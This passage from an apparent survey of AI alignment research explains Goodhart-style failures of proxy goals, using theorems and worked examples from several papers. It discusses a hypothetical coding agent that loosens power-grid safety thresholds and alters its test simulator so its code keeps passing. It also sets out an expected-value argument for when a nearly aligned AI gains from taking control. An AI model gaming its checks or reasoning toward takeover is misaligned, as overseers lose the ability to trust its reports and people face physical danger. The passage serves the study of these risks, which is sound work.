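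Developers are also unlikely to train an AI on bare survival. If they train it on a finer ranking with no perfect worlds, a single error can be fatal. The proof also works if g raises the score of an empty world to 1, rather than that of the humans' worst world, and then the chance that anyone survives approaches zero. In this model, an AI whose only goal was to keep humans alive would be harder to corrupt fatally than one whose goal distinguished between better and worse lives. This comparison assumes that scores cannot exceed 1. If an error could push an empty world above 1, one error would be enough to make either AI's goal fatal.

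### The thin spike

Counting exact disagreements is a crude test, because two functions could differ by a trivial amount everywhere. Cross and colleagues therefore also consider a world with n continuous degrees of freedom, each between 0 and 1, and continuous value functions with a minimum of 0 and a maximum of 1. Under their test, the probability that f and g differ by more than a tolerance α in a randomly sampled world must be less than β.

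They prove that for every f, and for every α and β between 0 and 1, a catastrophic goal passes. They build one as follows:

1. Start with a copy of f and flatten its extremes slightly, so that it stays a little above 0 and a little below 1. If the flattening is less than α, the test does not count it as a disagreement.
2. Find a world b that humans rate at 0. Around b, add a narrow cone that rises to exactly 1 at its tip.
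3. Around some other world, add a narrow cone that falls to 0, because every value function in the model must reach 0 somewhere.
4. Make both cones so narrow that the test lands in one of them with probability less than β.

The goal now agrees with f to within α almost everywhere, but its only maximum is at b. As any optimizer gets stronger, it concentrates probability more tightly around b. Because f is continuous, worlds close to b are nearly as bad as b, so expected human value falls to 0.

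The spike can be wide and still be easy to miss. In a world with ten degrees of freedom, a ball whose radius is a quarter of the full range takes up only about 2.4 millionths of the volume, so it would take over a million uniformly random tests to have a 95% chance of hitting it at least once. A real world has vastly more degrees of freedom, so random sampling can have almost no chance of hitting a region that is wide in every direction.

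As in the finite case, the construction can lead to extinction if b lies in a region of worlds without humans. But the humans' worst world may be one where everyone survives. The theorem shows that the test cannot rule out a fatal goal, but it gives no reason to expect the peak to be a world without humans.

A stricter test raises the strength needed to reach the spike. In the construction, flattening leaves the best ordinary worlds only α/2 below the tip when α is small, which is a gap of 0.025 if α is 0.05. For a rough figure, suppose the spike is flat-topped and occupies 2.4 millionths of the base distribution, while every other world scores 0.975. The even point between the spike and everything else is then at about k = 520, and cutting α to 0.01 raises it to about 2,600. As in the two-world example, rarity matters less than the gap, and making the spike a million times smaller only about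 doubles the even point.

The theorem has one exception, for researchers who already know which world is worst for humans. If there is a single worst world and the test checks exactly that world, no goal that passes can be fully catastrophic. Cross and colleagues point out that goals that are almost as bad can still pass.

### The right features in the wrong proportions

The last condition resembles the model of Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, except that the agent's goal rises with every attribute of the world that human value rises with. The goal can differ from human value only in how it trades these attributes against one another, so Cross and colleagues call it a tradeoff proxy.

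Such an agent never accepts less of one attribute without getting more of another, and it ends on the Pareto frontier, the set of feasible states where raising one attribute means lowering another. The theorem is that if the set of feasible states is bounded, every point on the frontier is the optimum of some tradeoff proxy. An η-catastrophic tradeoff proxy therefore exists exactly when humans value some frontier point at η or less.

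In a restaurant example, an agent buys ingredients and prepares meals, and it cares about both the number of meals and customer satisfaction. Better ingredients mean fewer meals. At one point on the frontier, the agent serves as many meals as possible and satisfaction is zero. Some tradeoff proxy leads the agent to that point, even though the proxy always increases with satisfaction when the number of meals stays the same.

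For example, suppose meals m and satisfaction s each run from 0 to 1, with m² + s² at most 1. An agent that maximizes 10m + s heavily favors meals but still leaves satisfaction at about 0.1, because keeping that much satisfaction barely reduces meals. An agent that maximizes m + s²/4 reduces satisfaction to zero, because its goal gives so little weight to the first small amount of satisfaction that even a tiny loss of meals outweighs it. Humans have the opposite preference for necessities. The first units of food or air are worth more to them than any later ones, so an error in an AI's goal about those first units can be fatal.

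Neth's two-feature world shows how large an error humans could survive. Its budget requires 2^x + 2^y to be at most 20, true utility is x + y, and the humans die if y falls below 1. Suppose the agent maximizes wx + y instead of ignoring y, where the correct weight w is 1.

| Weight w on x | Final y | Final x | True utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.32 | 3.32 | 6.64 |
| 2 | 2.74 | 3.74 | 6.47 |
| 5 | 1.74 | 4.06 | 5.80 |
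| 9 | 1.00 | 4.17 | 5.17 |
| 19 | 0.00 | 4.25 | 4.25 |

Even if the agent gives x nine times its correct weight and pursues its goal with unlimited strength, the humans still have just enough to live on. If it only doubles the weight, they lose less than 3% of true utility, so a small error in the goal does little harm here.

The result is very different if the budget is x + y at most 5. Any weight above 1, even 1.01, then sends the agent to the corner where y is zero. But when the error is smaller, it takes stronger optimization to get there. Suppose a world with y = 0 again starts out a million times less likely than one with y = 1. With w = 2, the two become equally likely at about k = 14. With w = 1.01, the agent gains only 0.01 from cutting y from 1 to 0, so they become equally likely at about k = 1,380.

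If the number of living people is one of the attributes, the theorem applies directly to survival. A goal that always favors more people, other things being equal, can still lead to a world with none if some state without people is on the frontier. That happens when removing the last people allows more of something else than any inhabited world could provide. If it is always possible to keep a few people without reducing anything else, no state without people is on the frontier, and no tradeoff proxy leads to extinction. For example, in the variant where x and y each have their own limit of 4, an agent that values both, in any proportion, raises both to 4.

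Fully catastrophic tradeoff proxies are rarer. They require a feasible state that is not comparable with any other, meaning that every other feasible state has more of some attribute and less of another. The restaurant with zero satisfaction doesn't qualify, because serving no meals with satisfaction still at zero would be worse. Cross and colleagues give a tilted diamond as a shape with such points, and they consider it "not terribly natural". They say the same of shapes that allow no partial catastrophe.

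### A guarantee that holds at any strength

Some kinds of closeness do protect against unlimited optimization. Suppose that f and g differ by at most ε in every possible world. Let x be the humans' favorite world and y the agent's. Then

f(y) ≥ g(y) − ε ≥ g(x) − ε ≥ f(x) − 2ε.

The first and last steps hold because the error is at most ε, and the middle step holds because the agent rates y highest. Humans therefore lose at most 2ε when the agent maximizes the proxy. The loss can reach 2ε if the agent overrates y and underrates x, each by ε.

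A similar argument covers weaker optimization. Expected g never falls as k rises, and expected human value, f, is always within ε of expected g. Expected f therefore never drops more than 2ε below where it started, however large k becomes.

Humans can survive quite a large error in the AI's goal. If they rate the best attainable world at 1 and no empty world above 0.3, they survive full optimization for any ε below 0.35. The margin narrows as their rating of the best empty world rises. If that rating is 0.95, ε has to be below 0.025.

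This is consistent with the spike theorem because the two results use different measures of closeness. The spike is an error of size 1 in a tiny region. If an AI's goal drifted by such a spike, the disagreement rate, which is an average, would barely change, but ε, the maximum error, would jump from almost nothing to 1. Fatal goals can therefore be arbitrarily close to human values as measured by the disagreement rate, even though every goal with a small enough ε is survivable.

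Developers would want the uniform guarantee, but it is probably infeasible. No amount of random testing can establish that the error is small everywhere, because a change around a single point can completely alter the largest error. Someone would need to compare the agent's judgment with the humans' in every possible world, including worlds unlike anything people have experienced. Humans may not have settled views about such worlds, in which case there is no definite f to compare with.

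Survival alone requires less than the full guarantee. It is enough that the agent rates some attainable world with living humans above every world without them by a fixed margin. The agent could meet this condition even if it were badly wrong about which lives are good. But the condition covers every world without living humans, so sampling can't establish it either. It would also fail if the agent had a distorted concept of what counts as a living human.

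### How likely are the fatal errors?

Cross and colleagues stress that their theorems show only that catastrophic proxies exist. They call the goal with the thin spike "not particularly natural" and expect the most natural goals that pass a strict test to be well aligned with humans. Their model doesn't include a distribution over the goals that training might produce, so they can't use it to calculate the probability of a catastrophe.

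An obvious candidate is a distribution that favors simple functions, since there is evidence that machine learning has such a bias. Human values plus a spike take longer to describe than human values alone, which would make the spike less likely. But the length of a description depends on the choice of universal Turing machine, an idealized computer that can run any program. Cross and colleagues note that this choice can make the probability of a given function arbitrarily large or small. Without a stronger assumption about how training works, this approach can't give a specific probability.

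The noise images are a reason to treat the spike as more than a mathematical curiosity. Nobody designed the networks to respond so strongly to these images, and a simple search finds them. The images are weaker evidence about the goals of capable AIs, because a search can set every pixel freely, while an AI has to actually bring about the world it prefers. Training on richer data may also produce concepts closer to human ones.

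Differences between people also provide evidence because, as Carlsmith points out, the extremal Goodhart argument isn't restricted to machines. Classical utilitarians, who want as much happiness and as little suffering as possible, have a lot in common with negative utilitarians, who care only about reducing suffering. Yet under extreme optimization, classical utilitarianism leads to a universe full of bliss, and negative utilitarianism leads to an empty one, with no people. If every small difference were ruinous, a person would have to distrust almost everyone else, and even their own later self after a book slightly changed their mind.

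Carlsmith doesn't accept that conclusion. He expects that very many people, given such power, would do far better than a paperclip maximizer, both in not killing everyone and in making the future a good place to live. If he is right, some differences in values are tolerable even under extreme optimization, and studying them may help us work out which errors in an AI's values would be tolerable too. The evidence is indirect, though, because nobody has ever had such power.

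### What a nearly right AI gains from taking control

The results so far assume that the agent can already optimize the world. An AI that is not yet in control also has to decide whether to seek control, and fragility matters to that decision. If small differences in values make a strongly optimized future nearly worthless, then a future that humans optimize for their own aims could be nearly worthless to the AI.

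Suppose an AI assigns a value of 1 to a successful takeover, 0 to a failed attempt and v to a future that humans control. Ignoring any objection it has to the takeover itself, it expects to gain from an attempt only if its chance of success is greater than v. If v is 0.99, it needs a better than 99% chance, but if v is 0.05, a 6% chance is enough. A goal that is close to human values in the relevant sense would keep v high and make a weak AI cautious. v would also stay high if humans did not optimize the future very hard, or if they reliably left the AI some of what it wanted.

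As the AI becomes more powerful, this protection shrinks. If success is nearly certain, even an AI that could get 99% of what it wants under human control has something to gain from taking over. So does an AI with excellent values that expects to run the world slightly better than people would. An AI that objects to killing could look for a way to take control without killing anyone, or give up the attempt. The more powerful it is, the more methods it has to choose from, so its objection is more likely to change how it takes over than whether it does.

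## A highly capable agent with a limited description of human preferences

Cross and colleagues proved that fatal goals can pass strict tests, but their model can't show how often training would produce one. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, March 2026) makes stronger assumptions and reaches a stronger conclusion. Under those assumptions, no method of writing or training a goal keeps a highly capable agent safe on average unless the goal contains a great deal of information about what humans want. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026), a later paper by the same three researchers, proposes another way to measure how bad a catastrophe is.

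An objective is consequentialist in this sense if it scores only outcomes. An outcome is the whole course of future observations, so the agent's actions matter only through their effect on those observations. The designers set the objective before the agent learns about its environment. The agent then works out how the environment responds to each possible policy, a plan for how to act in every situation, and follows the policy with the highest expected score.

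### A clumsy robot and a skilled one

A household robot that receives random motor commands will probably fall over, which does little harm. Now suppose that another robot understands physics and people perfectly, can build whatever it needs, and has a goal drawn at random from all possible rankings of worlds. It will rearrange the world into the reachable configuration it ranks highest, and it will dismantle houses, farms and people if they are in the way.

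*Contemporary value* is the expected value, by human standards, of the best policy that someone could choose without specific knowledge of the environment or of human preferences. Such a policy achieves very little, so contemporary value is close to the value of leaving the world alone. *Primordial value* is the expected value, also by human standards, when an agent with perfect knowledge of its environment pursues a goal unrelated to human preferences.

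Primordial value is usually far lower because the present world is a very unusual arrangement of matter. People have been improving it for thousands of years, and most of what they have built can withstand clumsy behavior. Many different sequences of motor commands leave a robot on the floor of an intact house. But the skilled robot can reach a vast number of worlds, and the few that resemble the present one have no special place in its ranking.

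This comparison underlies the paper's claim that catastrophic risk comes from competence rather than incompetence. In its main example, an AI agent writes software for a power system. If the agent acted at random, it would struggle even to get a change accepted. Suppose instead that it skillfully pursues a goal based on the number of outages and whether its code passes periodic simulator tests. Most outages are protective shutdowns, which happen when a sensor reading crosses a safety threshold. The agent therefore loosens the thresholds, then modifies the simulator so that its code keeps passing. Outages become rarer while the risk of a catastrophic blackout grows. The designers could penalize tampering with the simulator and any other failure they thought of, but there are too many possible failures to list in advance.

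Incompetence can still cause serious accidents. Sienicki and Sienicki distinguish systems that pursue a flawed criterion effectively from systems that fail to learn the intended behavior or carry it out badly, and they warn against assuming that the objective caused a failure. Marklund and colleagues concede that random actions could do great damage in some environments. Random keystrokes are harmless in an empty text file but may not be at the controls of a chemical plant. The claim about competence is more convincing for extinction than for harm in general. Killing people who live in many places, and who resist and adapt, normally takes sustained planning. A clumsy system couldn't do it unless someone had already put an extremely dangerous tool within its reach.

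### How much information a safe goal needs

The main theorem sets a minimum on the information that a goal must carry. Let r\* be the humans' true reward function, which scores outcomes as they would score them, with no score above 1. Let r̂ be the goal that the designers give the agent. If the agent's expected performance according to r\* is at least V†, then

I(r\*; r̂) ≥ (1/p) × D(V† ‖ V̄ + σ̄/2).

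The symbols have these meanings:

- I(r\*; r̂) is the mutual information between the two functions, the number of bits that r̂ reveals about r\*.
- V† is the safety threshold, the lowest expected value that counts as safe.
- V̄ is primordial value, and σ̄ is the standard deviation of the human score in that case. The σ̄/2 allows for negative scores and is unnecessary if there are none.
- D(a ‖ b) is the KL divergence between two biased coins, one that lands heads with probability a and one that does so with probability b. It equals a log2(a/b) + (1−a) log2((1−a)/(1−b)).
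- p is attainability. For each outcome, take the chance that a capable agent trying to produce it would succeed, averaged over the environments that the designers consider possible. Attainability is the highest such chance for any outcome.

Suppose the safety threshold is 0.5, the primordial term V̄ + σ̄/2 is 0.01, and attainability is one in a million. D is then about 2.33 bits, and dividing D by the attainability gives about 2.3 million bits. A fixed-length message describing the designers' preferences must be at least that long. Letting the length vary would reduce the average length by at most about 23 bits.

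| Attainability | Primordial term | Minimum information |
|---|---|---|
| Certain | 0.01 | 2.3 bits |
| One in a million | 0.01 | 2.3 million bits |
| One in a million | 0.0001 | 5.6 million bits |
| One in a billion | 0.01 | 2.3 billion bits |

Attainability affects the minimum much more than primordial value does. Dividing the primordial term by 100 multiplies the minimum by only about 2.4, while dividing attainability by 1,000 multiplies the minimum by 1,000.

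In computing terms, 2.3 million bits is a small amount, about 290 kilobytes. A 50,000-word book saved as plain text is about that size, though it contains less information than that because ordinary prose is predictable. The theorem becomes a serious obstacle only if attainability is far below one in a million.

### The proof in a simple case

The paper first proves the result for a simple world with an endless list of outcomes, each either safe or unsafe. Suppose, as in the example, that each outcome has a 1% chance of being safe and a one-in-a-million chance of being attainable, all independently. The designers know these odds, but not which outcomes the agent will be able to reach.

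1. Sort the outcomes at random into a million groups. Then choose one group at random and make its members the only attainable outcomes. Each outcome still has a one-in-a-million chance of being attainable.
2. The agent finds out which group is attainable and produces the outcome in it that scores highest on r̂. In effect, the goal names a favorite in every group.
3. The designers can't tell which group it will be. For the agent to be safe half the time, the favorites must have an average chance of 50% of being safe.
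4. If r̂ contained no information about human preferences, each favorite would have a 1% chance of being safe. Raising that to 50% takes at least 2.33 bits of information about the outcomes in the group. Making it certain would take about 6.6 bits.
5. The safety of outcomes in one group reveals nothing about the others, so the designers have to supply these bits separately for each group. A million groups at 2.33 bits each make 2.33 million bits. They can't save anything by covering some groups thoroughly and neglecting others, because an uneven distribution costs at least as much.

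The goal has to work as a contingency plan, with a safe choice ready for whatever turns out to be possible.

The same world shows how blind behavior can be safe even when nearly all attainable outcomes are unsafe. Suppose there is also an endless list of policies, 90% of which are safe. The first safe policy leads to the first safe attainable outcome, the second to the second, and so on, and the unsafe policies lead to the unsafe outcomes in the same way. Because the lists never end, the safe outcomes never run out. An agent that picks a policy blindly is safe 90% of the time, but an agent that blindly picks an attainable outcome and then finds the policy that produces it is safe 1% of the time.

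If "safe" means that humans are alive, the theorem implies that people have a less than even chance of surviving a fully capable agent when the designers' method puts fewer than 2.3 million bits about human survival into its goal. This chance is an average over the goals and environments that might arise, so some individual goals could still be safe by luck.

### When similar outcomes have similar value

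For the coding agent, an outcome includes every future request, all the data its software takes in, and the logs from testing and use. The paper suggests that describing one outcome could take terabytes, and that a contingency plan might need millions or billions of these descriptions. No existing system could store such a goal, because a neural network with a trillion parameters, at 16 bits each, takes up only 2 terabytes, and a goal the network represents can't contain more information than the network itself.

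Two outcomes that differ by one line in a log are normally equally good, so listing them separately would be wasteful. The paper therefore extends its theorem to outcomes grouped into cells. All outcomes in a cell have the same human value, the values of different cells are independent, and the agent knows the cell boundaries. The formula stays the same, except that attainability is now the chance of reaching any outcome in a cell.

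The paper argues that this does not help much. It considers an environment without randomness in which similar outcomes are equally attainable, so the agent can reach either every outcome in a cell or none of them. A cell is then only as attainable as a single outcome.

This assumption is hard to accept for broad cells, such as the set of all futures in which people have enough to eat. Even if an agent can't bring about one particular future down to the last log entry, it can probably bring about some future in this cell, and a more capable agent is more likely to succeed. The cell's attainability then approaches 1, and the minimum in the table drops from millions of bits to 2.3.

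Such a low minimum doesn't show that the goal would be safe. The theorem assumes that the agent already knows the boundaries of the cells, and the designers may find it hard to explain what counts as a future where people have enough to eat. How much they need to explain depends on the concepts the agent already has.

### Goldilocks' Law

The paper also proves that a poor description of human preferences can be useful if the agent is limited enough, a result called Goldilocks' Law after the fairy-tale girl who wants her porridge neither too hot nor too cold.

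The starting point is the set of policies that look best to someone without specific knowledge of the environment or of human preferences. At first, the agent picks among them at random, which gives contemporary value. Its designers then let it favor policies that score well on r̂, with a penalty for moving too far from the random choice. The resulting probability of each policy is proportional to

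P₀(π) e^(λ f̂(π)),

where P₀(π) is the starting probability of policy π and f̂(π) is its expected score on r̂. This is the Boltzmann form again, applied to policies instead of worlds, with λ in the role of k.

The theorem is that however few bits the designers can convey, some goal r̂ within that limit and some λ above zero make the agent's expected performance exceed contemporary value. The only condition is that some of the starting policies may turn out to be better than others, since otherwise choosing among them would gain nothing.

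The proof takes r̂ to be a small multiple of r\* plus random noise. The noise is as likely to favor a bad policy as a good one, so its effects cancel on average when λ is tiny, while the r\* term always favors the better policies. As λ rises from zero, expected human value initially rises at a rate equal to the coefficient on r\* times the average variance in the policies' true values.

For example, suppose half the starting policies have a true value of 0.6 and half 0.4, so the variance is 0.01. If r̂ is a tenth of r\* plus standard normal noise, expected value initially rises by 0.001 per unit of λ. This goal contains less than 0.002 bits of information about each outcome.

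The theorem does not establish the size of the total gain or the λ at which performance peaks. In the railway example, we can calculate that performance peaks at about k = 17 only because we know the human value of every switch setting. The designers of a real system would have to find the peak without that knowledge. The result also depends on starting from policies that are harmless on average.

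In practice, developers limit optimization by penalizing a language model for moving away from its pretrained version, or by stopping its training early. The paper interprets both as limits on how much the agent learns about its environment. Experiments have measured what happens as language models move further from their starting point. Quantilizers are limited by design, because they choose at random from the best fraction of a set of ordinary actions. Any such limit also restricts how much good the system can do.

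The paper's other proposed remedy is to keep teaching the agent about human preferences after deployment. People could comment on its behavior, it could ask about outcomes it is unsure of, and it could infer preferences from its surroundings. In the simple case, if the agent first reported which of the million groups was attainable, the designers would need to convey only 2.33 bits about that group, not 2.33 million bits about all of them. For this to work, the agent has to ask before it does anything irreversible, people have to be able to judge the options, and the agent has to accept their answer. The paper does not establish when continual updating would prevent a catastrophe.

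### Measuring how bad a catastrophe is

Primordial value is low only if a skilled agent with an unrelated goal would do great damage. In an early version of the March paper, Marklund and colleagues defined catastrophe in terms of such an agent. They now call that definition problematic because it depends on what the agent would likely achieve in a particular environment.

Their new definition uses two other reference values. Baseline value, V∅, is the expected value by human standards if nobody deploys the agent. Orthogonal value, V⊥, is the expected value of a course of events that has nothing to do with human preferences. More exactly, it is the value of a random sequence of states that is independent of r\* and comes from the probability distribution with the shortest description in some programming language. Performance V is η-catastrophic if

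V ≤ V∅ − η(V∅ − V⊥).

At η = 0.5, for example, the agent has destroyed value equal to at least half the difference between the two reference values. Cross and colleagues instead measure partial catastrophe by a fixed level of value.

The scale is partly meant to separate catastrophe from minor harm. A robot that knocks over a vase brings performance only slightly below baseline. The scale also avoids using the worst possible world as its reference point, because the usual concern is indifferent AIs, not malicious ones. Marklund and colleagues compare indifferent AIs to people who clear a rainforest. The animals die, but they would suffer far more if people set out to torture them.

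In a small model that illustrates the definition, the state of the world is a square on a 48-by-48 grid, with one especially good square and one especially bad one. Human activity has already brought the world near the good square and tends to keep moving it closer. Baseline value is about 7.8, of which 4.1 comes from the favorable starting position and 3.7 from later progress. Orthogonal value is zero, because a path unrelated to human preferences is as likely to pass near the bad square as the good one.

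An agent that prevented all further progress but left everything else as it was would have a performance of about 4.1. That would make it about 0.47-catastrophic even though it destroyed nothing that already existed, because the scale also counts missed improvements as losses.

A richer example is the computer game Minecraft, in which players gather materials and build in a world made of blocks. The designer wants a particular city, and a human player has worked on it for a long time before an AI arrives to help. In a world of 1,000 by 1,000 by 1,000 blocks with 440 types of block, the number of possible arrangements is about 2.6 billion digits long, and almost none of them contains a city.

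The researchers count only 12 symbols in the Python instruction to pick an arrangement uniformly at random. Another very short program fills the world with air. They argue informally that no program of 12 symbols or fewer could reliably produce a good city, because it would have to describe what the designer likes. Such a program also couldn't reliably produce a city the designer detests, like one where every building looks like a giant spider. Orthogonal value is therefore much worse than baseline value but much better than the worst case. An AI that pressed buttons at random would hardly change the world, so its performance would be only slightly below baseline.

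The argument depends somewhat on the choice of language, since someone could invent a language in which the ideal city had the shortest description. Marklund and colleagues consider such languages pathological. They leave open whether a deeper reason explains why simple states in ordinary languages tend to be undesirable.

### Does orthogonal value mean human death?

In the Minecraft example, the designer can lose a whole city without anyone dying. Every state of the game specifies where the players are and which way they are facing, so the players exist even in a world that otherwise contains only air.

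In reality, human bodies are themselves very complicated arrangements of matter. A short program that filled space with random particles would be no more likely to produce people than to produce cities. People also need conditions that such a program would not preserve. Marklund and colleagues mention that the human desire for oxygen matches the oxygen on Earth because humans evolved there. If the real future followed a sequence of states unrelated to human preferences, everybody would almost certainly be dead.

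But an agent can perform as badly as orthogonal value without producing that kind of future. A world where everyone lives in misery could have the same value, or a lower one if people consider some lives worse than no life. Performance is also an average over the designers' uncertainty. An agent that is 0.5-catastrophic might have an even chance of killing everyone, or be certain to destroy half of what people value without killing anyone.

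An agent could also kill everyone and barely register on the scale, because the definition allows future value to count for less than present value. In the grid model, each step counts for 90% as much as the one before. An agent that left the baseline course of events alone for 44 steps and then reduced all later value to zero would lose little more than 1% of baseline value. The researchers chose 90% only for illustration, and a figure closer to 100% would give late extinction more weight.

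### Which assumptions are doubtful?

The assumption that human preferences are independent across outcomes is most doubtful for models trained on human text. Such a model has been trained on descriptions of hunger, illness and death in thousands of settings and can apply what it has learned to new ones, so it doesn't need a separate instruction for every city where people might starve. The version of the theorem with cells allows generalization only within a cell, so learning that starvation is bad in one cell reveals nothing about the next. The paper claims that its results apply to any objective that modern industrial development produces, which is doubtful if those objectives draw on concepts that hold across many cells.

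An AI can understand human preferences without having them as its goal. The information the theorem requires has to be in r̂, the function the agent maximizes. If the agent already has an accurate concept of living humans, a goal that refers to that concept could be quite short. But training might attach the goal to something else, or the concept might fail in extreme cases, as image-recognition networks do when someone searches for the input that produces the strongest response.

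The theorem also assumes that human preferences are independent of what is attainable. The oxygen example counts against this, because people evolved to want things that Earth provides. An agent limited to ordinary changes on Earth would therefore choose among outcomes that mostly suit humans better than a random outcome would. It could also learn about human preferences from its surroundings, since a city full of hospitals is evidence that people want to be healthy. This protection weakens as the agent becomes more powerful, because an agent that can replace the atmosphere has many options that no human could survive.

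The theorem's requirement that the goal be independent of what is attainable also excludes a very simple safe goal. Suppose the agent's future observations include a record of its own actions, and its goal gives 1 to every outcome in which it does nothing and 0 to all others. This goal needs almost no information about human preferences, and the agent can always achieve it, which results in roughly contemporary value. The theorem doesn't cover this goal because the outcomes of doing nothing are both easy to attain and unusually good by human standards.

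The remaining assumption, a fixed goal that scores only outcomes, fits current language models poorly. Developers first train these models to imitate text, then usually train them further while limiting how far they can move from that starting point, and deploy them with frozen parameters. The paper acknowledges that these systems don't explicitly optimize a consequentialist objective once deployed. They might still behave as if they did, and the paper leaves the question of when they are safe to future research. The assumption is more plausible for an agent trained extensively on the results of long tasks, with little regard for how it achieved them.

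Finally, the model assumes that an agent whose goal ranks several outcomes equally will choose among them on the basis of the outcomes alone. An agent that gives every outcome the same score has no reason to rearrange the world, but in the model it picks an arbitrary outcome and brings it about with full skill. Its goal carries no information about human preferences, so by the theorem its expected performance is below the safety threshold. A real agent with this goal might just as well do nothing.

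The same goes for an agent that wants only ten paperclips. Many outcomes contain ten paperclips and living humans, and the agent could choose the one that takes the least effort. The model doesn't include a preference for less effort, so its minimum is the same for goals that are easy to satisfy and goals that always gain from more resources. It supports the claim that greater power makes a poorly specified goal more dangerous, but it can't be used to test whether it matters how much a goal gains from more resources.

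## Language models trained hard on a learned reward

The arguments so far rest on mathematical models, but chatbots allow some direct measurements, because developers train them on a proxy that they know to be imperfect. The usual method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People pick the better of two responses, and a second neural network, the reward model, learns to predict their choices by scoring each response. Developers then train the chatbot to produce responses that score highly, usually with a penalty on its KL divergence from the model they started with. The reward model learns from limited data and from people who make mistakes, so it overrates some responses. A chatbot trained hard enough on the reward model's scores will tend to produce the overrated responses.

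### Thin-tailed and heavy-tailed errors

In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) write the proxy score as U = V + X, where V is the true value of an outcome and X is the error. They first assume that X is independent of V, so knowing an outcome's true value doesn't help predict the error in its score. In one of their models, optimizing means keeping only the outcomes that score above a threshold, and stronger optimization means a higher threshold. They examine how the average true value of the remaining outcomes changes as the threshold rises.

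The answer depends on how common very large errors are. Under a normal distribution, which has thin tails, errors quickly become very rare as they get larger. Heavy-tailed errors take extreme values much more often than normally or exponentially distributed errors do. Financial returns are a standard example of heavy tails.

If true values and errors both follow a standard normal distribution, an outcome with a proxy score of 20 most likely has about 10 points of value and 10 of error, because two independent draws of 10 are far more probable than a single draw of 20. The split changes if true values stay normal but the error exceeds x with probability 1/x³, for any x above 1. An error above 20 then has a chance of one in 8,000, while a true value above 10 has a chance of about one in 10²³. Nearly all of the score must therefore be error, and the outcome is probably ordinary.

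The next table compares these two kinds of error as selection gets stronger.

| Outcomes kept | Bits of optimization | Average true value, normal error | Average true value, heavy-tailed error |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Best 10% | 3.3 | 1.2 | 1.3 |
| Best 1% | 6.6 | 1.9 | 0.7 |
| Best 0.1% | 10.0 | 2.4 | 0.3 |
| Best millionth | 19.9 | 3.5 | 0.03 |

The heavy-tailed error has a slightly smaller standard deviation than the other error, 0.87 against 1, and mild selection gives slightly better results with it. Someone who tested both proxies under ordinary conditions would therefore choose the one with the heavy-tailed error, which is the one that fails.

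Kwa and colleagues prove a general theorem for each column. If the tail of the error falls off faster than any exponential, and true value has no upper limit, the average true value rises without limit as optimization increases. If the error is heavy-tailed, and large true values are sufficiently rarer than large errors, the average true value returns to what it was before any optimization. They call this result catastrophic Goodhart, although average outcomes are no worse than at the start. Exponential error lies on the boundary between the two cases. With a standard exponential error and normal true values, the average true value levels off at 1.

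The KL penalty doesn't solve the problem. If scores under the starting model are heavy-tailed, some policy always has an arbitrarily high average score and a KL divergence arbitrarily close to zero. The policy behaves like the starting model almost all the time and very occasionally produces something with an enormous error. With the heavy-tailed error above, raising the chance of an error over 1,000 from one in a billion to one in a hundred adds at least 10 points to the average score and raises the KL divergence by about 0.22 bits. Raising the chance of an error over a million to one in 100,000 also adds at least 10 points, but raises the KL divergence by only about 0.0004 bits. A low KL divergence is therefore weak evidence that humans would survive, since one disastrous action among 100,000 ordinary ones could kill them.

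Such a policy exists, but training might not find it. Kwa and colleagues think it more likely that the score and the divergence would both grow, in which case true value could rise too. Developers can also rule out heavy tails by capping the reward, but this has drawbacks. For example, a stock-trading agent with a capped reward has no incentive to keep a large loss from becoming a ruinous one.

Kwa and colleagues tested whether two open reward models, with about 1.4 billion and 7 billion parameters, have heavy tails. They used the models to score 30,000 random strings of text fragments and 16,000 strings written by a chatbot. The scores looked thin-tailed, apart from an ambiguous result for the larger model on random strings. They then searched for the strings that the larger model would score highest. The best string they found was so improbable that a chatbot using it 1% of the time would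 have a KL divergence of about 19 bits, and its average score would rise by less than 0.03. However, there are more than 10²⁰⁰⁰ possible strings, so a better search might find much higher scores.

### Errors that depend on the true value

The theorem with the good outcome requires errors to be independent of true value, but in several earlier examples they are not. In Neth's two-feature world, true utility is x + y and the proxy is x, so the error is −y, and the proxy overrates a world most when humans have the least y.

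Kwa and colleagues acknowledge that independence probably fails for real reward models, and they show that thin tails are not enough without it. In their example, true values again follow a standard normal distribution. The error is normal with a standard deviation of 2 if the true value is between −1 and 1, and zero otherwise. The proxy is right on average at every true value, but a very high score is much more likely to come from a mediocre outcome with a large error than from an excellent outcome. Even very strong selection therefore yields outcomes whose true value is hardly ever above 1.

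*On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) distinguishes a weak form of Goodhart's law, in which further optimization of the proxy is useless, from a strong form, in which it is harmful. Its analysis assumes independent errors. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (Majka and El-Mhamdi, 2025) drops that assumption and defines four possible results. Goodhart's law doesn't apply if the proxy stays correlated with the true goal and the goal reaches its maximum. In the benign case, the correlation fades but the goal still reaches its maximum. In the weak case, the expected value of the goal stays below some level short of the maximum, and in the strong case it falls to its minimum.

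In the first of two worked examples, the goal and the error are jointly normal, and the goal varies more than the error. Selecting for a high score is then benign whatever the correlation between the two, since the average true value of outcomes that score above m grows in proportion to m. This offers limited reassurance, because a joint normal distribution has the same linear relationship between proxy and goal everywhere, so it can't represent a proxy that works in ordinary conditions and breaks down in extreme ones.

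In the second example, the goal has an average of 1 and a minimum of 0. Errors are heavy-tailed and tend to be largest where the goal is lowest. Among outcomes that score above m, the average true value shrinks roughly as 1/m^(b−1), where a higher b means a thinner error tail. If the smallest possible error is 1, outcomes that score above 100 have an average true value of about 0.0001 when b is 3 and about 0.000001 when b is 4. Thinner tails make the result worse here because an error of a given size is then stronger evidence that the true value is low. We therefore can't conclude that a proxy is safe from the thickness of the tail alone.

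### Is the strong case the default?

*Take Goodhart Seriously* calls the strong case "a plausible default" for general-purpose AI under continued optimization. Its definition of "strong" is looser than Majka and El-Mhamdi's, since the goal only has to decline, not reach its minimum. The paper argues that avoiding the strong case requires the error to have a thinner tail than the goal. Human preferences are complex and depend on context, so a proxy leaves many features of the world unconstrained, and the error can grow along any of them. Developers also can't write down the true goal, so they can't work out in advance where further optimization starts to do harm. The paper concludes that developers should limit optimization on principle, by stopping training early or restricting the size of the model.

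It adds that a trained model almost never satisfies even the objective its developers wrote down, because the network can represent only some functions, the data is finite, and training stops short of the best solution. The resulting error is in addition to the flaws in the objective.

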